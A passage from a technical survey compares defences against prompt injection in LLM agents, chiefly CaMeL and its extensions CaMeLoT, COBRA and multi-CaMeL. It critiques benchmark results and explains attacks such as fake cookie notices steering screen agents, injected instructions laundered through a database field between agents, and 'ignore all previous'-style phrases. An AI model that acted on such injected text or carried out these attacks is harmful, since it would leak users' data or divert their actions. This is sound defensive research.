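| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptArmor | 78.0% | 35.4% | not listed | not listed |
| MELON | 65.1% | 35.4% | not listed | not listed |
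| Progent | not listed | not listed | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 70.5% | 22.9% | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 33.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two attack columns come from different kinds of attacker. AgentDyn uses one generic template, not adapted to the defence, that presents the planted instruction as important. In METAPI, an attacker model rewrites each payload for up to 12 rounds after seeing how the agent responded. DRIFT let through under 1% of attacks in AgentDyn and nearly 23% in METAPI. The tasks and models also differ, but a fixed template probably makes some of these defences look stronger than they are.

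METAPI can also give the attacker model a description of how a defence works, but its main comparison uses one shared set of attacks, built around the path the ordinary agent takes. Many of these attacks try to change a value in a call that the task needs. CaMeL is most exposed to this kind of attack when its policies are off, but few of the attempts demonstrably reached it. Wang and colleagues name AutoDojo as concurrent work that builds adaptive attacks into AgentDojo. AgentDojo should be a more informative place to attack CaMeL, because CaMeL completes many more of its tasks than of METAPI's.

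Agent-Sentry's comparison pools tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. CaMeL, run live with GPT-4o-mini, had 31.0% utility, stopped 99.3% of attacks and took 26.6 seconds per run. Progent, evaluated on recordings, had 93.7% utility, stopped 88.4% of attacks and took 4.3 seconds.

The two utility figures measure different things. The researchers kept a legitimate recording only if the agent had completed the task, so Progent scored a success whenever it didn't block the recorded run. Having no defence would have scored 100%. CaMeL had to complete each task itself. Some of the recordings came from a second model, Qwen 3.5, which the researchers used where GPT-4o-mini had failed. CaMeL's 31.0% is also an average over seven settings, three of them from AgentDyn. If CaMeL again completed nothing in those three, it averaged about 54% in AgentDojo's four.

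Some of the figures for other defences look unreliable too. In *Evolution Under Fire*, adding Progent to the Qwen3.5 agent raised the number of successful attacks from 180 to 510 out of 560. Progent only refuses calls, so it shouldn't make more attacks succeed. The increase suggests a problem with how it was connected or scored.

### Whether fixed plans give up too much

Li and colleagues argue that CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn reveals a weakness that AgentDojo did not. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a named file, the planner can determine from the request alone that the agent must read the file and then send the money. A defence can appear both safe and useful on such tasks even if it never changes its first plan.

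Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to adapt to what it finds and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page might include an instruction to log in first. These helpful instructions also hurt the performance of some detectors. With GPT-4o, the ProtectAI detector kept the agent from completing any task, even without an attack, because it couldn't tell the helpful instructions from malicious ones.

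The count of six also supports an argument for CaMeL. An operator whose work resembles AgentDojo would lose about six percentage points of utility by giving up every task that needs replanning. AgentDyn measures how CaMeL performs on such tasks, but not how common they are. An agent that pays invoices from a fixed folder may encounter very few, whereas one that shops on unfamiliar websites will encounter them constantly.

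But this reply can't account for all of CaMeL's losses. In the *SecureClaw* rerun, CaMeL failed 68 of AgentDojo's tasks, far more than those six can explain. The 49-point loss on AppWorld happened with no policy blocking anything. The ordinary agent's AppWorld runs had a median of 24 tool calls, so CaMeL's planner may often have had to write a long program without seeing any data. The results don't separate tasks that no advance plan could solve from tasks where the planner wrote a poor program, a problem that better models should reduce.

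They can help much less with AgentDyn's helpful instructions, because completing those tasks requires the agent to let text from a stranger add a step, which control-flow integrity forbids. CaMeL can do this only if its planner foresaw the step and wrote a branch for it. A good planner may well foresee a login page, but it won't foresee every step.

Adding a detector or a gate to CaMeL can't recover these tasks, since neither can add the missing step. An operator who needs these tasks completed must let the planner respond to tool results, as DRIFT does, and accept a weaker guarantee. A person could also approve each unplanned step, but AgentDyn doesn't test this. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask completed fewer tasks. Another untested option is to send predictable requests to CaMeL and the rest to an ordinary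 agent, where only detectors and gates would protect them.

### The few combined runs

The main comparisons in all four papers test CaMeL on its own. They measure its drawbacks and show where it doesn't fit, but not what happens when an operator adds another defence to it. Two of the papers do measure other combinations of defences, both on the ordinary agent loop.

*Evolution Under Fire* includes a version of MELON that also repeats the user's request after each tool result. MELON runs each step a second time with the request hidden. If the agent still proposes a similar call, the call probably came from the retrieved text, and MELON stops the run. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, MELON alone reduced successful attacks to zero, so repeating the request could not reduce them further. The agent completed 3 of 60 tasks with MELON alone and 2 with the repeated request added.

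On Agent-SafetyBench, repeating the user's request alongside MELON lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 72.8% to 70.5%, but helpfulness fell from 47.8% to 34.3%, and the share of runs that finished with a valid score fell from 97.1% to 82.8%. Repeating the request without MELON gave 42.5% helpfulness and 97.5% valid runs, so combining the two controls produced less helpful responses and fewer valid runs than using either alone.

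Agent-Sentry combines three checks. A classifier judges each action first, an approved list of argument values settles some of the doubtful cases, and a language model judges the rest. On the researchers' own set of recordings, the full stack allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and stopped 96.8% of attacks. The language model alone, with a tuned prompt, allowed 98.0% and stopped 95.4%. Layering changed accuracy very little. Its main benefit was speed, because only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model, which cut the added delay from 2.4 seconds per run to under a tenth of a second. Sequeira and colleagues also say that Agent-Sentry can run alongside detectors and other guardrails, but they report no results for such a combination.

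AgentDyn can't measure what a detector adds to CaMeL, because CaMeL already scores zero there on both attack success and utility. The detector could not lower attack success any further, and its false alarms could not reduce utility, so a useless detector would get the same scores as a perfect one. A better experiment would use tasks that CaMeL can complete, switch its policies on, and confirm that each attack reaches the quarantined model and tries to change a value that the program will use. It would then compare the agent with no defence, with CaMeL alone, with the detector alone and with both.

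## Checks added before, inside and after a dual-model pipeline

A few projects come closer to that experiment because they add checks to a dual-model pipeline instead of an ordinary agent. Tallam and Miller propose filters at CaMeL's entrance and exit. CaMeLoT examines the plan after the privileged model writes it and before any tool runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen and uses a second model to check the quarantined model's description of the screen.

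### Screening requests, auditing replies and grading confirmations

CaMeL treats the user's message as trusted, so Tallam and Miller propose screening it before it reaches the privileged model. The screen would check the reputation of any links, look for phrases such as "ignore all previous", and measure how statistically unusual the text is. These tests suit crude attacks, but the restructuring email described earlier, if pasted into a request, would probably pass the last two because it is fluent business prose.

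Tallam and Miller propose an audit after the pipeline to catch replies that mislead the user, which CaMeL's policies don't check for. It would scan each reply for override phrases, suspicious links and contradictions with the business task, and only replies that pass would reach the user. A false alarm would therefore withhold a harmless answer, whereas the user would still see the answer with the warning that Willison suggested.

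The third proposal concerns files that the user uploads but someone else may have written. Every value taken from these files would carry a label such as `from_user_upload`, and policies would block its use in irreversible actions unless someone with authority granted an exception. If the user uploaded the meeting notes containing Bob's address, the program could read the address but not send an email to it. The label would not protect against text pasted directly into the request.

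Tallam and Miller also want to recover some of the legitimate work that CaMeL blocks. They describe its default as refusing any call whose arguments derive from untrusted data, and would replace that with three tiers:

- **Green:** the agent may read public or openly labelled data after a basic check of its origin.
- **Yellow:** the agent may change things in the user's own environment, but asks for a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted.
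- **Red:** for irreversible or external actions, such as emails and payments, CaMeL's full checks remain and the user must also give multi-factor approval.

The red tier is stricter than CaMeL alone, but the other two are looser. In the yellow tier, a call that CaMeL would have refused goes ahead if the user clicks "yes". The paper's example of a yellow action is moving a file to a shared folder, which could expose it to everyone with access to that folder.

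They propose separate fixes for side channels. If the number of times a loop runs depends on a secret, the interpreter would enter a strict mode that blocks state-changing calls or asks the user about them. In their example, a loop fetches a web address a secret number of times. Strict mode wouldn't stop that leak, because fetching a page doesn't normally change state. Their other two suggestions, capping the number of repetitions or combining the repeated requests into one, fit the example better. For leaks through errors, they would have tools return an ordinary value that records success or failure, so the program can handle both outcomes in the same way.

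The combined system remains a proposal. The paper reports no end-to-end test of it, and so no attack success rate or utility. It says the request screen adds under 5 milliseconds of delay, based on internal tests that it doesn't describe. The accuracy of over 90% that it cites for the reply audit comes from a benchmark for judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, which is a different task from spotting an attack. Its claim that tiered rules preserve over 90% of legitimate workflows is based on evaluations of access control in cloud systems, not of CaMeL.

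### Turning a plan into something a program can check

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies just before the interpreter makes it. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that some rules apply to the whole run. In a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts, a rule might require the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. The agent would break this rule by failing to make a call, so no single call would violate it.

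Other rules do concern a particular call, but CaMeL enforces them late. If the agent needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL can refuse that final step only after the agent has spent time and model calls on a long investigation. CaMeLoT could reject the same plan at the start.

It does this by translating the plan into a finite model, a simplified map of everything the program could do:

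1. CaMeLoT parses the program and picks out its tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. It converts them into a finite-state machine, *M* = (*S*, *s*<sub>0</sub>, Δ, Σ, *L*). *S* is the set of points that the program can reach, *s*<sub>0</sub> is the start, and Δ contains the possible moves between points. Σ contains the updates that happen on each move, such as recording that a tool has run, and *L* lists the facts that hold at each point.
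3. It ranks the origin of every variable as trusted, user, untrusted or quarantined-model output, in that order. A computed value takes the least trusted origin among its inputs.
4. An existing program called nuXmv, a model checker, explores every path through the machine. It either confirms each rule or returns a path that breaks it.

The machine leaves out the conditions on branches and loops, so it includes both sides of every branch and any number of repetitions of every loop. This keeps the model finite and lets the checker catch bad paths even if they seem unlikely, but the checker can also reject a safe plan because of a path that the program would never take.

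The rules use computation tree logic, which describes what must happen along the possible futures of a program. One of them is:

AG(`call_send_direct_message` ⇒ `recipient_trusted`)

AG means "on every path, at every point", so the formula requires the recipient to come from a trusted source whenever the agent sends a direct message.

Nikolaou and colleagues apply this rule to a plan much like the earlier one for Bob's document. The program reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends a direct message to that address. The program's machine has five points: the start, the three calls and the end. After the second call, the machine marks the address as tainted because the quarantined model produced it. The third call sends a message to this tainted address, so the plan breaks the rule. CaMeLoT turns the failing path into a plain-language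 explanation and asks the privileged model for a new plan.

If the user had included Bob's address in the request, the planner could write it directly into the program. The plan would pass because CaMeLoT treats literal text in a program as trusted. CaMeLoT would therefore also accept an address that the planner made up to satisfy the rule.

The accepted plan in the paper handles a security alert. It fetches the alert, checks the sender's reputation, scans the attachments, confirms which computer is affected, opens a ticket, requests approval, isolates the computer and resolves the ticket. Two of the rules it must satisfy are:

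- A[¬`call_isolate_host` U `confirm_host_called`]: on every path, the agent doesn't isolate a computer until it has confirmed which one is affected.
- AG(`call_create_incident_ticket` ⇒ AF(`call_resolve_incident` ∨ `call_escalate_to_ir_team`)): whenever the agent opens a ticket, every path eventually resolves or escalates it.

The plan satisfies the first rule because it confirms the computer three steps before isolating it, and it satisfies the second because its last step resolves the ticket. Moving the isolation step to the front would break the first rule, and deleting the last step would break the second.

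The plan also passes a rule labelled "human approval before strong action", although the rule only requires the agent to have *requested* approval. The program isolates the computer without checking the answer. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so the rule works as intended only if the approval tool itself halts the program when a person refuses.

### What CaMeLoT adds to CaMeL

Nikolaou and colleagues first measured how much of CaMeL's enforcement they could reproduce before a program runs. They expressed 22 of its 28 AgentDojo policies as logical rules. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can currently read a file. They then ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. They allowed plan repair only for programs that CaMeLoT couldn't parse.

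| Outcome | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Both allowed the plan, and it did the task | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan, but it didn't do the task | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT allowed a successful plan | 9 |
| Only CaMeL allowed a successful plan | 7 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how many tasks the combination would lose. CaMeL alone completed 49 tasks. If both systems had to approve each plan, 42 would remain, assuming that they judged equivalent plans. Six of the seven lost tasks were in the office-workspace suite, where CaMeLoT often can't determine in advance whether to trust a tool's output and so treats it as tainted. Plan repair might recover some of these tasks, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

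For rules that both systems enforce, CaMeLoT avoids runs that would have failed but adds little protection. Its extra protection comes from rules that CaMeL can't express. To test these, the team made seven unsafe versions of the safe security plan, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven. A simplified CaMeL, which tracked only tainted values and enforced checks on two tools, rejected one. This gap was expected because the team chose the rules to go beyond CaMeL's abilities.

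In a second version of this test, a model wrote the plans from users' requests. In one request, the user says a colleague raised a suspicion over the phone, time is short, and the agent should skip the approval and isolate the computer. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan and three other bad ones, and CaMeL rejected none of the four. An attacker could persuade an employee to write such a request, and a screen that looks for phrases like "ignore all previous" might well let it through. A fixed rule about the plan doesn't depend on recognising the deception, so it partly reduces the risk created by CaMeL's trust in the user.

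CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the request. Given a request to check recent transactions and change a password if anything looks suspicious, it produces a rule that changing the password must remain possible after the agent has read the transactions. On AgentDojo, it identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of 97 tasks, or 88 with credit for actions that the request makes conditional. A mistake could block a correct plan, so the model only fills in fixed templates, which ordinary code converts into logical formulas. When four models wrote the formulas directly, the weakest produced a fully valid set for only 12 of the 97 tasks. In 20 controlled cases, rules made from the templates rejected every bad plan and accepted every good one.

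CaMeLoT is a fork of CaMeL's public code. Its new layer has to intercept the program between the planner and the interpreter, and send the planner an explanation when the program fails. An operator without access to CaMeL's internals couldn't add this layer.

Sending the planner an explanation at this stage is safer than CaMeL's retry loop, because no tool has run yet and the explanation depends only on the program and the broken rule. An accepted plan still goes through all of CaMeL's checks, so the extra layer can't approve a call that CaMeL would refuse.

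### Planning for a screen that the planner cannot see

CaMeLoT checks every branch of a plan, including those the agent is unlikely to take. This would help agents that operate a screen, because their plans contain dozens of branches. But its rules refer to tools with a fixed meaning, such as `send_direct_message`, whereas a screen agent mainly clicks at coordinates, and the same click could close a window or confirm a payment.

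An ordinary screen agent looks at a new screenshot after every step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) couldn't let CaMeL's planner do this, because any part of the screen might contain an attacker's text. In their approach, *single-shot planning*, the planner writes one program before the agent looks at anything, and that program covers every situation the planner can foresee.

Suppose that the user wants this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The planner doesn't know whether a browser is open, let alone which page it shows. The program therefore works in repeated rounds of three steps:

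1. **Observe.** A quarantined vision model describes the screen.
2. **Verify.** A function called `verify_hypothesis` gives this description to a language model, together with a prediction such as "a weather website is open". The answer must be OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. **Act.** The interpreter takes the branch written for that answer. If the website is open, the program asks the vision model for the position of the search box and clicks there. Otherwise, it follows a different branch to open the browser or find the site.

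The planner never sees the answers, so text on the screen can't add a step to the program, but it can affect which steps run. In CaMeL's AgentDojo plans, 79% of branches depended only on values inside the program, such as a loop counter, compared with 9% in the screen plans. About half of the steps in a screen plan were fallbacks that any single run would not use, and each gives an attacker another possible path to steer the agent towards.

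The team tested this design on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications. They report that isolation retains up to 57% of a larger model's performance. To get this figure, they took the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved on its own and gave the isolated version five attempts at each. It solved 62 at least once, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The 28% figure is closer to what an operator would get, because the system has no reliable way to pick the successful attempt out of five. It may somewhat overstate the performance lost to isolation, since the undefended agent probably wouldn't solve all 109 tasks again either.

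The paper also reports a gain of up to 19% for a small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Its score rose from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the isolated version had three attempts and the ordinary one had one. Both scores also include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. Without those tasks, and with one attempt each, the isolated version solved 51 of 339 tasks and the ordinary agent solved 60. Isolation therefore modestly reduced the performance of the small model, which also had a stronger model to write its plans.

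The quality of the plan mattered more than the choice of vision model. On one set of 60 tasks, three quite different vision models scored between 65% and 68% with five attempts. On a smaller set of 17, changing the planner raised the score from 4 to 12. Instructions on how to plan also mattered, as the system solved 35 of the 60 tasks in three attempts with `verify_hypothesis` and the guidance on using it, but only 11 with neither. Better planners should therefore reduce the loss of utility without changing the security design.

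### Asking a second model about the same screen

Foerster and colleagues tested branch steering, in which false cues make the agent follow a harmful path already in the plan, using the fake cookie notice described earlier. When the program queries the vision model for the notice's position, the model returns the position of the attacker's advertisement, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site.

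Advertising networks often check where a link leads, so the team also built a version that goes through an intermediate website. The first fake notice leads to a harmless site that doesn't check the advertisements it shows, and a second fake notice there leads to the attacker's site. This works because the program looks for a cookie notice on every new page and has no record of which page it should have reached.

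The plan still limits the damage an attacker can do with false answers. An attacker can send the agent to the wrong site with one false answer. Diverting a payment is much harder, because the user's task must already include a payment and the attacker must produce at least two consistent false answers, such as one for the recipient field and one for the confirmation button.

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data-flow policies, because clicks have no fixed meaning that a policy could check, and tried redundancy instead. In one set-up, an independent model compares each proposed click with the page's underlying structure (the DOM), which may mark an area as an advertisement. A stronger set-up adds another vision model, typically from a different company, which compares the screenshot with the first model's answer. If any checker flags a possible attack, the run stops.

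| Result | DOM check | DOM check and second vision model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake cookie notices caught | 6 of 10 (standard image advertisements) | 5 of 10 (HTML5 advertisements) |
| Harmless tasks flagged in up to five attempts | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Model cost for 17 tasks, five attempts each | $11.57 | $18.37 |

CaMeL without these checks cost $5.40 on the same tasks, so the checks doubled or tripled the cost. They caught roughly half the attacks. Each test had only ten runs, so the true detection rates could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 90%. The two columns also cover different attacks, so they don't show that adding a second vision model made detection worse. An HTML5 advertisement is harder to catch because the attacker writes part of the page's structure and can replace the advertisement label with a cookie label.

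In nearly all the false alarms, a checker classified a real cookie notice as fake. Stricter checkers would catch more attacks but also block more ordinary browsing.

The team also altered the pixels of an advertisement on a medicines website. The user had asked for the natural products database, but the altered image made the vision model click a link to a particular drug and explain that the drug was a natural product. The click landed on a genuine link outside the advertisement, and the explanation matched the instruction, so the attack got past both checkers even at a setting that accepted many false alarms. The second vision model judges the first one's answer and explanation, so a persuasive false answer can mislead both models, and their errors are not independent.

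Asking a more specific question sometimes helped more than getting a second opinion. When the program looked for a *button* that dismissed the notice, the standard advertisement didn't fool it, because advertisers can't put a real button in that format. The planner can make its questions this specific without added overhead, though an HTML5 advertisement could include a convincing button.

### Limiting what each branch may do

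COBRA, a later system described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), tries to make a wrong choice of branch harmless instead of detecting the false cue. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, a trusted model limits which sites each branch may contact, which tools it may use and which values it may send.

COBRA checks the web request that a click produces, because the click itself reveals little. If a fake cookie notice sends the browser to a site that isn't on the list of allowed sites, a proxy between the browser and the internet refuses the request. If the user has approved a description of the site's operations, the proxy can also check details such as the recipient of a payment. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts.

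The team's benchmark, STEER-Bench, has 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. On the cases that ordinary agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a plain dual-model agent, so isolating the planner barely helped. None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, which retained 97% of the dual-model agent's utility and raised four false alarms in 138 legitimate runs. When the team switched off, for each group of attacks, the component meant to stop it, the average success rate rose to 87.6%. This is direct evidence of what those components add to a separated planner.

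The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it violates the limits attached to the plan. An attacker who persuades the agent to buy a worse product from a permitted shop might violate none of them. The result of zero successful attacks is therefore strong evidence that COBRA enforces its limits, but weaker evidence that the limits capture what the user wants. Zingrillo and colleagues also tested COBRA on four published benchmarks, where it stopped all 1,259 attacks within its threat model; another 53 fell outside that model. The agent completed 79% of its tasks while under attack.

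Nine of the STEER-Bench attacks tried to make the agent do something outside its plan, which control-flow integrity should prevent. The plain dual-model agent still failed in 89% of these cases, probably because its plan fixes the clicks but not what the website does in response. Control-flow integrity may therefore protect a screen agent much less than it protects an agent with named tools.

Baya, the agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, avoids this problem by giving the planner named operations, such as searching a shop's products, instead of clicks. It completed 77.8% of tasks on a web benchmark, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent that had the same operations and a browser. In a separate security test, no attack on it succeeded. Its threat model excludes attacks that steer the program between existing branches, but a checker like CaMeLoT could analyse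 the named operations, and a person could read the program before it runs. However, someone must prepare the operations for each website, which the Baya team did by hand.

### Which additions can weaken the pipeline

Whether an addition can weaken CaMeL depends more on what it can do than on its position in the pipeline. A check that can only refuse calls leaves CaMeL's other protections in place, but a change can weaken them if it allows a call CaMeL would have refused or gives the planner new information. The table applies this distinction to the designs above, and its third column is inferred from how each design works.

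| Addition | Access it needs | Effect on CaMeL's protection | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request screen | The user's message | Only blocks more | Proposed |
| Reply audit | The final reply | Only blocks more | Proposed |
| Labels on uploads | The interpreter's labels and policies | Only blocks more | Proposed |
| Graded confirmations | The policies | Loosens some checks, tightens others | Proposed |
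| CaMeLoT | The plan, and a route back to the planner | Only blocks more | Tested without injected text |
| Second model on screen readings | Each answer from the quarantined model | Only blocks more | Tested, with about half the fake notices caught |
| COBRA's limits | The plan, and the agent's network and tool traffic | Only blocks more | Tested on its own and outside benchmarks |

Small design changes could alter these entries. For example, a request screen that only passes or refuses messages can't influence the plan, but one that rewrites them would be writing the planner's instructions. An attacker who could influence the rewriting would then have a new route to the planner.

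Foerster and colleagues made this kind of trade when they adapted FIDES, the design that calls its planner at every step, for screen tasks. FIDES normally hides all results from the planner, so the planner can't choose a branch based on what is on the screen. The team therefore let it read yes-or-no answers. They acknowledge that a planner asking enough questions could eventually learn everything on the screen, so they capped each run at 15 actions and 70 function calls, and each result at five uses, which limits the leak but doesn't stop it. The modified system solved 33% of the 60 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 42% for the CaMeL version. It used about 30 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used about twice as many as that agent.

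A check that can only refuse requests may still leak information through its refusals. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs about a plan that reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model write a reply using both, and tries to send that reply to the attacker. CaMeL-style labels block the message, but an attacker who can see the refused request and its arguments can still learn about the notes whenever the reply depends on them. For this plan, revealing only the name of the refused tool leaks nothing.

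CaMeLoT avoids this leak because it rejects plans before the agent has read any private data. A gate that acts during the run can block an email after the agent has read such data. If the gate reports the block to a shared log or an outside monitoring service, the report should name the email tool but leave out the recipient, text and attachment.

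## CaMeL agents that call other CaMeL agents

The additions described so far are checks around a single agent, but an operator can also add more agents. Many products use an orchestrator, which takes the user's request and calls several specialised agents as tools. If CaMeL protects every agent, the operator has combined a pipeline-owning defence with copies of itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's main guarantee no longer holds in this arrangement, even though the agents connect without trouble because each one is just another tool to the agent that calls it.

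### Control-flow integrity for a group of agents

They describe such a system as *M* = (*A*, *H*, *T*), where *A* is the set of agents, *H* records which agent may call which, and *T* is the set of ordinary tools. The agents form a tree with the orchestrator at the top, and every other agent has exactly one parent. Agents communicate only when a parent calls a child and the child returns an answer.

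Each agent writes its own plan, so the system's full plan is the orchestrator's program with each call to a child agent replaced by the program that child would write, and so on down the tree. The system has control-flow integrity if only trusted information, chiefly the user's original request, determines this expanded plan.

A single CaMeL agent plans only from its user's request. A child agent has no user and gets its request from its parent's program. CaMeL trusts this request even though the program may have built it partly from tool results.

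### How a database entry becomes a request

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a working attack on three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The version below uses invented names and wording to show the mechanism. The user asks the orchestrator to look up Mark's department and email him to confirm it, and the orchestrator's planner writes:

```
department = query_database_agent("Which department does Mark work in?")
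query_notification_agent(
    f"Email Mark to confirm that his department is {department}")
```

Suppose an attacker can edit the department field and adds, after "Sales", an instruction to send the staff list to an outside address.

1. The orchestrator's interpreter sends the question to the database agent, whose planner writes a program that looks up the field.
2. The database agent returns the contents of the field. Neither its planner nor the orchestrator's planner reads them.
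3. The orchestrator's interpreter inserts the contents into the message for the notification agent.
4. The notification agent's planner reads the whole message as its user's request and writes a program that sends both emails.

Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the attacker's sentence, which was tool data in the orchestrator, reached the notification agent as part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*.

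The orchestrator's interpreter has the information to prevent this, because its labels record that the department came from a tool. An operator could write a policy that blocks any call to another agent whose message contains a value from a tool. That should stop the attack, but it would also stop the legitimate task, because the message is the only way to tell the notification agent what the department is.

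Protecting each agent separately does stop some attacks. In the attack from *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), a user with access to private records asks a simple question, such as which department Mark works in. An injection in a public table makes the database agent also fetch every employee's social security number, then makes the orchestrator tell a notification agent to email the numbers to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried this attack on agents that each ran CaMeL, and it failed in all five trials.

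Five trials are weak evidence by themselves. Against the three most vulnerable models that Naik and colleagues tested, the attack succeeded about once in every 4 to 56 queries. At those rates, five attempts on an undefended system would all fail between 24% and 91% of the time.

CaMeL's design gives a better reason to expect the attack to fail. The database agent's planner writes its query before any model reads the public table, so the injection can't add a query for private records. The question about Mark's department also doesn't require an email, so the orchestrator's program probably contains no message that could include the injected text. Boundary laundering is possible only when a task feeds one agent's answer into another agent's request.

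### The proof and the assumption behind it

Peters-Gill and colleagues claim that this failure is general, and that any hierarchical system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has control-flow integrity on its own.

The proof concerns the agent that holds the untrusted tool. In a tree of two or more agents, this agent must have a child or a parent.

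If a CaMeL agent has a child agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will make it call the tool and then send the child an instruction that depends on the result. The child plans from that instruction, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

If an agent with a tool that returns untrusted text has a parent, some request will make the parent call the agent, which uses the tool and returns the result. The parent then calls the same agent again with an instruction that depends on that result, so the agent plans from untrusted text that it fetched itself. Two agents are therefore enough for laundering.

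Both arguments rely on the paper's *expressivity assumption*, which has two parts. First, for every tool an agent can use, some request must make the agent call that tool and return the result to the user. Second, for every pair of tools, including other agents, some request must make the agent call one and pass the other something that depends on the result.

The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption, and an operator can design a system in which it is false. A calendar agent might accept only a date and a room number instead of a written instruction. A database agent might return only a department name from a fixed list, which ordinary code can check, as in the exception that Willison allowed for the dual-model pattern. Neither interface could carry the attacker's sentence. But a general-purpose orchestrator is meant to pass one agent's findings to another in ordinary language,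 so the assumption describes its normal use fairly well.

The proof also infers, with little argument, that the child's plan depends on untrusted data because the child's instruction does. This holds if the inserted text can change what the planner writes, which is plausible for any language model that reads free text. But a planner that reads "his department is Sales", followed by the attacker's sentence, may still write a program that sends one email. The proof's conclusion is that some request breaks the guarantee. It doesn't establish how often inserted text changes the plan, that most requests are dangerous, or that most attacks would work.

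### Separating the message from the data

Their remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, gives every call between agents two arguments. The `message` is an instruction that the child's planner reads. The `variables` are values that the child's program can use but its planner can't see. The call about Mark becomes:

```
query_notification_agent(
    message="Email the recipient to confirm the department provided.",
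    variables={"recipient": "Mark", "department": department})
```

The notification agent's planner writes a program from the message alone. When the program runs, it fetches the department with a tool called `get_variable` and puts it in the email. Mark's email might contain the attacker's sentence, but that sentence can't make the agent send another email.

The planners' instructions tell them to pass tool results through `variables`, but multi-CaMeL doesn't rely on their obedience. Its interpreter enforces two rules:

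- The message must not depend on any tool output.
- Every value passed through `variables` keeps its labels when it reaches the child.

Banning tool output from messages restores control-flow integrity. An agent can still pass another agent something that depends on a tool result, as the expressivity assumption requires, but the receiving planner no longer reads it, so the proof's next step fails. Keeping the labels lets the child apply CaMeL's data policies. For example, the notification agent could refuse to send to an address that came from a database strangers can edit.

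As with a single agent, untrusted data can still affect which of a program's existing branches runs. In one published run, the user asks which sensors on a cooling unit are relevant to an overheating compressor. The orchestrator's program gets a list of sensors from one agent and passes it to another through `variables`. If the second agent's answer begins with an error marker, the program asks again without the list. Someone who controlled that answer could trigger the second request but couldn't add another to the program.

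The guarantee also depends on the interpreter's labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits CaMeL's error in labelling assignments in branches that don't run. The string-insertion error described earlier would be more serious here, because orchestrators naturally build their messages by inserting values into strings. The message rule works only if the implementation tracks those values correctly. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs, so it avoids the leak through CaMeL's retry loop.

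The argument covers only trees of agents. If several parents could call the same agent, each call would have to start a fresh conversation, or text from an earlier call could later enter the planner's context. Agents that share a memory or message one another freely have no single boundary where an interpreter could apply the rule. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave those systems to future work.

### Other controls on the same boundary

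An operator who can't rebuild the interpreter might try to guard the messages between agents instead. Several projects start from the problem that data and instructions share one natural-language channel. *DelegateGuard* (2026) therefore treats any agent that has read tool output as adversarial by default. None of the controls below has a reported test on CaMeL agents, so their likely effect on boundary laundering is inferred.

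Naik and colleagues recommend a monitor or filter before and after every exchange between agents. Such a detector could easily go between the parent's interpreter and the child's planner. It would be more useful there than inside a single CaMeL agent, because it would check text that a planner is about to read. It would still miss some attacks. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the email attack when it ran every agent. When it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents below it, the attack succeeded about once in 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model reworded the injection in a way that hid its purpose, so the suspicious text never reached the orchestrator. A CaMeL program that has the quarantined model summarise a page before passing it on could hide an injection from a detector in the same way.

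Checking whether a message serves the user's goal has similar limits. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* demonstrates attacks that evade such checks even when advanced models perform them. It proposes ControlValve, which generates a graph of the permitted calls between agents and blocks any run that departs from it. In the example about Mark, the graph alone wouldn't block the attacker's extra email, because that email goes through an agent the task already needs. ControlValve also adds rules about context, which would stop the email only if they covered the recipient.

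Signed messages address a different weakness. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), signing each message and recording its origin reduced successful injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a laundered message would have a valid signature because it comes from the orchestrator. The record of earlier contributors could reveal that some of the text came from a database, but that would help only if the receiving agent used the record to keep that text away from its planner.

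*SafeFlow* (2026) is closer to multi-CaMeL. It keeps untrusted data labelled across messages and delegated tasks, and delays consequential actions until it has checked the whole path from source to action. This could catch the attacker's extra email at the end of the run, whereas multi-CaMeL keeps the email out of the plan from the start.

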